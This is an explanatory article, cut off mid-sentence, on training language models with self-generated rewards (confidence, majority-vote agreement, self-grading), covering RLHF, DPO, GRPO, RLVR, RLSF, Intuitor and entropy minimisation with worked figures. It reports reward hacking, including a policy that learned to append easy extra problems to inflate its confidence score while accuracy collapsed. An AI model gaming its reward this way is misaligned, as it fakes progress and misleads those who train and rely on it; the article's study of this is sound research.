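# Reinforcement learning from self-feedback for post-training large language models

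## What is self-feedback, and how does it fit into post-training?

Reinforcement learning from self-feedback is a family of methods for training large language models in which the model supplies its own reward. Depending on the method, the reward is based on how confident the model is in an answer, whether its separate attempts at a question agree, or the grade it gives its own work. No person labels the answers, and there is no answer key. These methods belong to post-training, the stage of development that turns a general text predictor into a usable system. Most of their techniques come from earlier methods that learn from human preferences or from answers checked for correctness.

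### From predicting text to acting as a policy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly unlabelled text. Post-training covers what developers do to the model afterwards. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) describes it as fitting a broadly capable model to particular tasks and to its users' needs.

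Training a model only to predict text is not enough, because people write many things they would not want a model to repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers about the topic.

The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) treats this as the main division in the field, between off-policy methods, which learn from text produced elsewhere, and on-policy methods, which learn from text the current model has just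 produced. Off-policy text can introduce behaviour that the model would not reliably reach alone, while on-policy training works on the situations that the model's own outputs lead to.

Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning is unavoidable. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy during training. Writing x for the prompt, y for the answer and π for the policy, the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

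π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores the rollout. Most of the relevant methods assign it only once, when the answer is complete.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to obtain such a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much later work follows the version that OpenAI used to make GPT-3 follow instructions, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning on answers that hired labelers had written. The pipeline then has three steps.

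The first step is to collect comparisons. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Comparing answers is easier than writing them but still subjective, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Next comes the reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a token. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

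P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If they are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen; if A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues fitted reward models with some labelers held out. The models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by the labelers they were trained on and 70% of those made by the held-out labelers.

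In the last step, the policy trains against the reward model, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy samples answers, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. The advantage is the actual score minus the expected score. Training raises the probabilities of the answer's tokens when the advantage is positive and lowers them when it is negative. PPO also computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability before the update, and removes the incentive to move this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. This limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the whole pipeline to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

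There is an obvious danger in step three. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and a policy that trains hard enough against it can find text that scores well and reads badly. This is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. The usual protection is a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's probabilities move from those of a reference model, here the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own rollouts, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where π₀ is the reference model. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they separate. The full objective is then

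maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and rollouts and β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty besides the limits of the reward model: it preserves variety, where a policy without it might settle on a single high-scoring answer.

### What DPO, GRPO and RLVR change

Three later methods each alter a different part of this pipeline.

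Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed. It keeps the objective and the comparisons but does away with the reward model. The objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by β, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 2.7. Solving the equation for the reward gives r = β · log(π* / π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels, and the comparisons can train the policy directly. However, the pairs normally come from a fixed dataset, and Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out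 in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that it may cover the policy's answers poorly once the policy has changed.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which changes how the advantage is computed. PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. GRPO drops the value model and instead samples a group of rollouts for each question, 64 in the original work. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

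Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a checking procedure. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe. In *DAPO* (2025), for instance, an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the known solution and −1 otherwise. The checker is typically a rule or a set of software tests, but it can also be a model that decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent (*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, 2026). Such a checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model. But somebody has to provide the solution or the tests, and the method suits only tasks whose answers are easy to check.

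Systems differ in whether they use a KL penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) found that most RLVR systems of the time combined GRPO with a standard KL term, and *DeepSeekMath* set the term's coefficient, β, to 0.04. *DAPO* omits the term on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. *DAPO* uses a reward that checks correctness, and its argument applies less easily when the reward only estimates correctness, because the penalty was originally meant to guard against a fallible reward.

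### Self-feedback replaces the reward

The source of the reward and the algorithm that uses it are thus separate choices, as Yang and colleagues stress. Self-feedback changes only the source, replacing r(x, y) with a reward computed from the model and leaving the rest of the objective alone. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use the same objective, expected reward minus β times KL, with a reward for matching the majority of the model's own answers. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, run the ordinary RLHF pipeline but replace human comparisons with ones generated from the model's confidence.

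Self-feedback is any training signal computed from the model's own probabilities, answers or judgements, without human labels, reference answers or a separate evaluator. It comes in three kinds, which a single arithmetic question can illustrate.

Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a car that drives 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. The trip takes two hours out and one hour back, so the car covers 120 kilometres in three hours and its average speed is 40 km/h. An easy mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 45. Suppose the policy produces eight rollouts, five ending in 40 and three in 45. Under RLVR, a checker with the answer key gives each correct rollout a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The group's mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so under GRPO each correct rollout has an advantage of about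 +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29.

A confidence reward uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens. One version is the gap in probability between the most probable token and the second most probable one at the final number. If one rollout reaches "40" with probability 0.7 against 0.2 for the next candidate, its reward is 0.5. If another reaches "45" with 0.5 against 0.4, its reward is 0.1. The correct answer is 40, so the correct rollout gets the higher reward here, but only because the model was less confident in the wrong answer. If the model had been confident enough in 45, the wrong rollout would have gotten the higher reward.

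An agreement reward scores a rollout by whether its answer matches the one most rollouts give to the same question. Here, five of the eight rollouts answer 40, so they receive 1 and the other three receive 0. The advantages are the same as those from the answer key. If most rollouts had answered 45 instead, the same calculation would have pushed the policy towards 45.

For a self-judgement reward, the model reads its own answer and writes a score, a comparison or a verdict. It might recalculate the hours, find that 45 doesn't account for the longer time spent at the lower speed, and mark that rollout wrong. But it might also repeat the mistake while grading and mark the rollout right.

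| Method | What produces r(x, y) | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to human comparisons | Comparisons of answers |
| RLVR | A rule, test suite or proof checker | A solution, test or formal statement for each task |
| Confidence reward | The policy's token probabilities | The question |
| Agreement reward | A vote among the policy's rollouts | The question and a rule for matching answers |
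| Self-judgement reward | A grade that the policy writes | The question and a grading prompt |

A conventional reward model or answer key stays fixed while the policy trains against it, but when the reward comes from the current policy, every update also changes the rewards of the next batch. If training increases the votes for 40 from five to seven, the confidence and agreement scores for 40 both tend to rise, although the answer is no more correct than before.

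### Borderline cases

Self-feedback has no separate evaluator, which rules out some forms of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the RLHF pipeline with a language model in place of the human labelers. For example, a developer might train a small model on a larger model's comparisons of the small model's answers. This needs no human comparisons, but training passes on some of the larger model's ability to recognise things that the small one cannot. RLAIF counts as self-feedback only when the judge is the policy or a copy of it.

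A frozen earlier copy of the policy counts as the model itself. Van Niekerk and colleagues, for example, have a frozen model generate and rank answers, then fit a reward model to the rankings. That reward model is a separate network, but everything it has learned about the answers comes from the model they started with. If somebody fine-tuned the copy on fresh human judgements before using it as a judge, it would be an ordinary reward model and would no longer count as the model itself.

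Feedback from a code interpreter is not self-feedback, even when it involves no human labels. In Absolute Zero, for example, a model generates its own programming tasks and a Python interpreter checks the solutions. He and colleagues class compilers and proof checkers as external rewards because the result of running a program does not depend on the model's own judgment. The distinction depends on where the reward comes from. Yang and colleagues note that some systems call Python during a rollout and are then rewarded for matching a reference answer, so Python helps produce the answer but does not grade it. Similarly, a policy that calculates with Python and is then rewarded by majority vote is learning from self-feedback, even though outside information has entered its answers.

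Some rewards resemble confidence but do not count as self-feedback. VeriFree, one of the methods in the survey by Yang and colleagues, rewards a chain of reasoning according to the probability that the policy then gives to the known correct answer. The probability comes from the model, but the method needs an answer key to compute the reward.

Methods that use human-written principles are the hardest to classify. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a short list of written rules. If the judge is the policy or a copy of it, this meets the definition of self-feedback, because the rules are general and nobody has labelled an individual answer, even though people set the standard. Yang and colleagues place models that train on their own judgements at the boundary between human-grounded evaluation and evaluation without people, because many of them still rely on supervised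 starting data, human-written prompts or a judging format that somebody designed. Human involvement is therefore a matter of degree, and any self-judgement method needs at least a grading prompt.

### Why let a model reward itself?

One motive for self-feedback is to reduce the human work of labelling. Ouyang and colleagues had to screen and train their contractors, write detailed instructions for each task and answer their questions. RLVR avoids human comparisons, but Yang and colleagues observe that people must still write a solution or test for each new task. In specialised fields, only experts can do this. Self-feedback needs little more than questions, so in principle it could use far more of them.

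The other motive is that people can no longer judge the answers to some tasks. He et al. argue that reliable ground truth becomes harder to obtain as models match or pass human experts in specialised domains. Yang et al. add that reasoning traces are growing longer, and that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors in them.

The cost argument for self-feedback is straightforward, provided the cheaper signal is good enough. The argument that some tasks are too hard for people to judge is weaker than it looks. Human limits matter less where a formal checker exists. A proof assistant such as Lean, for example, can check in seconds a proof that would take a mathematician years to find. The case for self-feedback is strongest on tasks with neither a checker nor a competent judge, but on those tasks it is also hard to confirm that the model's assessments of its own answers are reliable.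 Van Niekerk and colleagues present their method more modestly, as an addition to existing post-training rather than a replacement for RLHF.

### Names

The literature has no settled vocabulary. "Internal feedback", "intrinsic reward" and "self-rewarding" all overlap with self-feedback. He and colleagues use the term "unsupervised RLVR", which, unlike self-feedback, includes compilers and proof checkers but excludes general methods in which a model grades its own open-ended answers. Even a single method can have more than one name. He and colleagues list one confidence method as RLIF, while Yang and colleagues call it Intuitor in their survey. In earlier reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" described rewards for curiosity, which send a policy towards unfamiliar situations, whereas a confidence reward concentrates the policy on what it already favours.

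Here, "self-feedback" means the general approach, and its three kinds are confidence rewards, agreement rewards and self-judgement rewards. He et al. call confidence rewards "certainty-based" and agreement rewards "ensemble-based". "RLSF" refers only to the method of van Niekerk et al., which ranks answers by confidence.

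## How can a model's confidence serve as a reward?

A confidence reward scores an answer using the model's own token probabilities. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces these probabilities anyway. It also works on text that has no short final answer to compare, such as a computer program. But the reward is only useful if the model is right more often when it is confident.

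### How RLSF ranks answers

RLSF, the method of van Niekerk and colleagues, builds on a finding by Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou. They showed that making a model start its answer differently is often enough to get it to work through a problem step by step, and that the model then tends to be more confident in its final answer.

For each training question, a frozen copy of the model produces ten answers, one starting from each of the ten most probable first tokens. It then picks the most probable token at every step, which is known as greedy decoding, so the answers differ only because their first tokens do. In the car problem from the previous section, an answer that starts with "40" gives its result immediately, while one that starts with "First" will probably continue with some working.

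The method then locates the final answer inside each text. It appends the words "So the answer is", lets the model finish the sentence, and searches the original text for the model's completion. The matching tokens are the answer span. At each token in the span, the method takes the gap between the top two probabilities, and the answer's confidence is the average of these gaps. For example, suppose a span has two tokens, with top probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 at the first and 0.40 and 0.35 at the second. The gaps are 0.85 and 0.05, so the confidence is 0.45.

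Van Niekerk and colleagues use the gap between the top two token probabilities because the top probability alone can be misleading. A top probability of 0.50 is a narrow lead if the runner-up has 0.48, but a wide one if the remaining half is spread over thousands of tokens. However, the gap measures confidence only in the final answer, so a faulty derivation scores as well as a sound one if the model is equally confident in the answer it reaches.

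The method ranks the ten answers by confidence and forms preference pairs, which replace the human comparisons in the usual RLHF pipeline. One version uses PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and a second uses DPO to train the policy directly on the pairs.

With PPO, the policy in RLSF is rewarded by a reward model that estimates, from the text alone, how an answer would have ranked by the original model's confidence. RLSF never uses the policy's own current confidence as a reward. Van Niekerk and colleagues tested two of these reward models on pairs of mathematical answers that people had already judged. The models scored the better answer higher in 76% and 81% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence therefore carries information about quality, though a fair number of the training preferences are probably wrong.

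### Expected calibration error

RLSF is meant to improve calibration as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

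ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, and it gets 75% right. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 55% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. A lower ECE means better calibration. The formula ignores the sign of each difference, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

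### What RLSF achieved

Van Niekerk and colleagues trained three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Phi-2, and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had been fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek R1. GSM8K and MultiArith are sets of arithmetic word problems, while CommonsenseQA and ARC Easy are multiple-choice tests. The baselines are each model before this training, either answering once or using ten-path decoding, which generates ten answers as above and keeps the most confident one. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, both in percent.

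| Model and test | Untrained, one answer | Untrained, ten paths | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.67 / 42.86 | 58.52 / 41.46 | 58.62 / 41.92 | 50.73 / 38.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.44 / 20.75 | 77.77 / 22.22 | 78.06 / 18.35 | 71.62 / 25.12 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.57 / 12.24 | 89.18 / 10.94 | 88.14 / 12.54 | 84.74 / 17.43 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.12 / 7.43 | 99.01 / 4.12 | 98.83 / 7.81 | 96.13 / 10.52 |
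| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.46 / 25.12 | 58.91 / 23.11 | 61.13 / 19.64 | 59.79 / 30.91 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 96.96 / 16.12 | 96.28 / 3.03 | 97.04 / 5.12 | 97.05 / 18.83 |

With PPO, accuracy rose in five of the six comparisons, though negligibly on ARC Easy. The largest gain was Phi-2's, from 54.46% to 61.13%. The most practical result is that in most comparisons the trained model came close to ten-path decoding or slightly beat it, while writing one answer per question instead of ten. Accuracy fell only for Qwen on MultiArith, by more than a percentage point. Ten-path decoding did slightly worse still on that test, so picking the most confident answer was already a poor rule there before training.

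The calibration results are more mixed than the accuracy results. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K rose by about five points, but its ECE fell by less than one point and remained near 42, probably because its confidence rose along with its accuracy. Gemma's calibration got slightly worse on both arithmetic tests.

On ARC Easy, by contrast, RLSF cut Gemma's ECE from 16.12 to 5.12. Gemma was already answering 97% of these questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most three points of the original ECE. The rest must have come from underconfidence, which a method that favours confident answers is well suited to fixing. It is less clear whether the method can also fix overconfidence. In one example from van Niekerk and colleagues, the model still chose the wrong multiple-choice answer after training, though the probability of that answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712 and that of the right answer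 rose from 0.004 to 0.138.

DPO did worse than PPO, possibly because its preference pairs stay fixed while the policy changes. DPO reduced accuracy in all four arithmetic comparisons and raised ECE in five of six ECE comparisons. Van Niekerk and colleagues report that the PPO version also beat an RLHF baseline on arithmetic. They tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Intuitor and self-certainty

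*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intuitor, which uses a confidence score for each rollout directly as the reward, without preference pairs or a reward model. The score, called self-certainty, covers every token of the rollout, including the reasoning.

Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating all tokens as equally likely. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives token j a probability of pⱼ, the score at one position is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution U to the model's distribution p:

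KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · pⱼ)

A rollout's self-certainty is the average of this score over all its positions. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score at one position uses the natural logarithm of four times each token's probability. If each probability is 0.25, every logarithm is 0 and so is the score. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the logarithms are about 1.03 for the first token and −0.92 for each of the others. Their sum is −1.72, and dividing by four and reversing the sign gives 0.43. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 2.08.

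Self-certainty was first used to choose among finished answers. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) sampled many answers to a question and looked for a score that would pick out a correct one. With many samples, self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better than the alternatives they tried. They argue that a single mistake can still affect an average over hundreds of tokens because an early error also lowers the model's confidence in the steps that follow, even if those steps contain no further errors.

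Intuitor replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty. Suppose four rollouts on one question have self-certainties of 20, 22, 23 and 23. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. Training makes the first rollout less likely and the last two more likely. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave the advantages unchanged, because only relative confidence matters.

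With right-or-wrong rewards, the policy learns nothing from a question if every rollout is correct. But self-certainty scores are almost never exactly equal, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies even tiny differences. Almost every question therefore changes the policy, whether or not the differences in confidence are meaningful.

### How well Intuitor works

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition math problems, with seven rollouts per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.005. For comparison, they trained the same model using GRPO with the reference answers. MATH500 contains 500 test problems of the same kind. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict a program's output. The figures are percentages.

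| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, Intuitor achieved roughly three quarters of the improvement that GRPO achieved using the correct answers. After ten updates, the Intuitor-trained model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, slightly higher than at the end of training.

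The results on code are more surprising, because neither training run included any code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole rollout, not just its result, teaches habits that carry over to other tasks. They observed that Intuitor models began to reason in ordinary language before writing a program.

The LiveCodeBench advantage looks fragile, however. Without the KL penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1% on that test, below the untrained model's score. The advantage also mostly disappeared in larger models, for which Zhao and colleagues had to change the training recipe. Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0% with Intuitor and 20.0% with GRPO, and Qwen2.5-14B scored 30.0% and 29.6%. On CRUXEval-O, Intuitor kept an advantage of about four points with both of these models.

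Intuitor scores answers with the current policy. When Zhao and colleagues used the frozen starting model instead, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an extra problem and its solution to its answers. The easy extra text raised the average confidence, but accuracy on the real questions collapsed. Scoring with the current policy avoided this in the same experiment, although later studies found that longer Intuitor runs also deteriorate.

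Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) independently tested Intuitor in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They trained three models on MATH and averaged each model's accuracy over 12 tests in mathematics and science. Intuitor raised Qwen3-1.7B from 39.18% to 43.46%, nearly matching the 43.81% reached by GRPO with correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 24.02% to 34.48%, compared with 36.09% under GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained little, rising from 24.68% to 24.91%, while GRPO raised it to 27.55%. Zhao and colleagues had found a larger gain for the same Llama model, from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH.

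Even these numbers somewhat overstate how well Intuitor would do without known answers. Lu and colleagues saved the model at several points during training and reported the version with the best accuracy on a validation set. Choosing that version requires questions with known answers, so someone without them would have to decide when to stop training some other way.

### Entropy minimisation

Entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. At a single position it is H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For the four-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

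Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models to lower their entropy in three ways. The simplest, EM-FT, uses no reward. The model writes an answer, and training adjusts the parameters directly to concentrate the next-token distribution at each position. The other two use reinforcement learning. EM-RL-token rewards a rollout with minus the sum of the entropies at its positions, and EM-RL-sequence rewards it with the logarithm of its total probability. Both methods only make the policy more or less likely to produce each rollout, depending on its reward.

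The experiments trained 7-billion-parameter models of the Qwen family on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts without labels. EM-RL-token raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%. GRPO with correct answers reached 42.1%, and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others, reached 43.9%. On two coding tests, EM-RL-token scored 27.0%, between GRPO's 25.4% and RLOO's 27.5%. EM-FT did nearly as well in mathematics, at 40.2%, but hardly improved coding. Here too, a validation set determined when to stop the reinforcement learning runs.

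Agarwal and colleagues also looked for cases where the approach fails. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EM-RL-token raised accuracy on MATH-500 only from 40.6% to 41.0%, while RLOO with answers reached 52.0%. They also tried a task in which a model reads statements by a particular person and predicts whether that person would agree with a new one. The three methods left accuracy unchanged at about 66%, evidently because a model's confidence about people in general is a poor guide to what one individual values.

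*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from lowering entropy on a single unlabelled example for about ten training steps. A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem without its solution, which suggests that the training mainly changes how the model uses what it has already learned.

### RLSC

Reinforcement Learning via Self-Confidence (RLSC) uses the probability of the complete answer as the reward. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, arrived at it by asking what majority voting does to a model. Voting favours the most common answer, so training on votes should make repeated samples agree more often. The probability that two independent samples are identical is

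F = Σ π(y | x)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, F is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. With 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 0.66. F is also the average probability that the model gives to its own samples, so one can increase it by sampling answers and reinforcing each in proportion to its probability. No vote is needed.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 or 20 steps on the questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with 16 samples per question. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose less, from 84.3% to 86.3%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 19.2% to 15.8%. Li and colleagues note that the original model often failed to work properly under their test conditions, so part of the large gains may come from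 fixing the form of its answers.

The contribution of the confidence weighting is also uncertain. Li and colleagues recommend adding a small constant, such as 0.1, to each answer's weight to make training more stable. For long answers, this constant is far larger than the probability, so all the samples end up with nearly equal weight. An answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of about 7 in a trillion. Li and colleagues left a full test of the constant's effect to later work.

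### What the formulas reward

He et al. describe all of these rewards as ways of reinforcing high-confidence predictions. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) shows mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that rewards based on self-certainty, token entropy and the average log-probability of a rollout all lower the policy's entropy. But the formulas can still rank the same two answers differently.

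| Reward | Text scored | Probabilities that matter most | Combination over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSF's gap | Answer span | The top two | Average |
| Self-certainty | Whole rollout | The many unlikely tokens | Average |
| Token entropy | Whole rollout | The likely tokens | Sum or average |
| Log-probability | Whole rollout | The token actually written | Sum or average |
| RLSC | Whole rollout | The token actually written | Product |

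Confidence measures can disagree because they give different weight to likely and unlikely tokens, the head and the tail of the distribution. Suppose the probabilities in the four-token vocabulary are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 at position A, and 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 at position B. One token is by far the most likely at A, while at B two tokens are almost equally likely and the other two are very unlikely. The top-two gap is larger at A (0.80 against 0.02) and entropy is lower (0.59 against 0.79), so both measures rank A as more confident. Self-certainty ranks B as more confident, with a score of 1.27 against 0.90 for A.

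Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of which are irrelevant at any given position, so the score depends mainly on how close to zero their probabilities are. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so the irrelevant tokens affect it much less.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also point out in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* that the gap, entropy and self-certainty depend on the distribution at each position but not on which token the model then samples, whereas a reward based on log-probability depends on the sampled token. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and the model samples the second, the gap is still 0.85, but the log-probability is −3.0 instead of −0.1.

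Scoring the whole text also combines very different kinds of tokens into one number. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of this by sorting the tokens of each rollout by self-certainty and using the average self-certainty of only one band as the reward. Rewarding the most certain tenth of tokens produced fast early gains that later largely disappeared, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement.

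Length also affects the formulas differently. A sum of log-probabilities can only fall as a text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, 100 tokens score −10.5 and 200 tokens score −21.1, so the reward favours short answers regardless of quality. Averaging removes this penalty, but the policy can then raise its reward by adding text that is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that answers rapidly shrank and accuracy collapsed when they rewarded the sum, while answers became too long and training destabilised when they rewarded the average. Intuitor also tended to lengthen answers, but its accuracy improved.

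The formula alone does not determine how a confidence reward affects answer length, though. Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems using averaged versions of four rewards: self-certainty, token entropy, log-probability and the top-two gap. With each reward, the average answer length fell within 100 steps from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while GRPO with real test cases kept it at about 5,300.

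The starting model probably explains much of the difference. The Qwen2.5-3B base model in the Intuitor experiments wrote fairly short solutions, and spelling out routine steps could make it more confident. The model that Jin and colleagues used had already learned to reason at great length. Such reasoning contains many words like "but" and "wait", where the text changes direction and the next token is hard to predict, so cutting these words raises average confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that they become rarer during training on confidence rewards, even though they often mark where a model checks its work.

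## How can agreement among a model's own answers serve as a reward?

An agreement reward needs only the model's finished answers, not the token probabilities that a confidence reward uses. It builds on an older finding that the most common of many sampled answers is often more accurate than a single one.

### Why the most common answer is often right

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this finding to answer questions. The model works through a problem several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the method selects the most common final answer, even if the reasoning behind it varies. With 40 samples per question, the language model PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 56.5% when it wrote a single answer by greedy decoding.

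One explanation for why agreement can indicate correctness is that correct solutions, however different, end in the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Voting can therefore pick the correct answer even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. Of 40 samples, about 12 would give the correct answer, and if the other 28 were scattered, each wrong answer might get no more than three or four votes.

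But voting makes matters worse when the samples agree on a wrong answer more often than on the right one. Suppose a question has only two plausible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of five samples is then right 68% of the time, and a majority of 41 about 90% of the time. If each sample has a 40% chance, those figures fall to 32% and 10%. This could happen with the earlier car problem, where many samples may answer 45 because averaging the two speeds is a natural mistake.

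Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. First, the model's most probable answer can be correct but lose the vote because of random sampling. More rollouts make this less likely. With two possible answers, the chance that the less probable one wins a vote of m rollouts is at most exp(−2m·d²), where d is the distance between the more probable answer's probability and one half. For 64 rollouts, this bound is 28% if d is 0.1 and 0.6% if d is 0.2. Second, the model's most probable answer can itself be wrong. More rollouts then make the wrong answer more certain to win, and the votes look just like those for an easy question that the model gets right.

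Votes can still contain information that token probabilities lack. When Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted each of PaLM's votes by the length-adjusted probability of the solution that produced it, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, no better than with a plain count. The model had assigned nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

### From voting to training

Voting multiplies the computation needed for each answer, so it is natural to train its benefits into the model. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had PaLM-540B write 32 solutions to each training question, then fine-tuned it on every solution that reached the most common answer. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and leaves a 20% tip. Two solutions reach $108, while a third leaves out the appetizer and reaches $96, so the method keeps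 only the first two.

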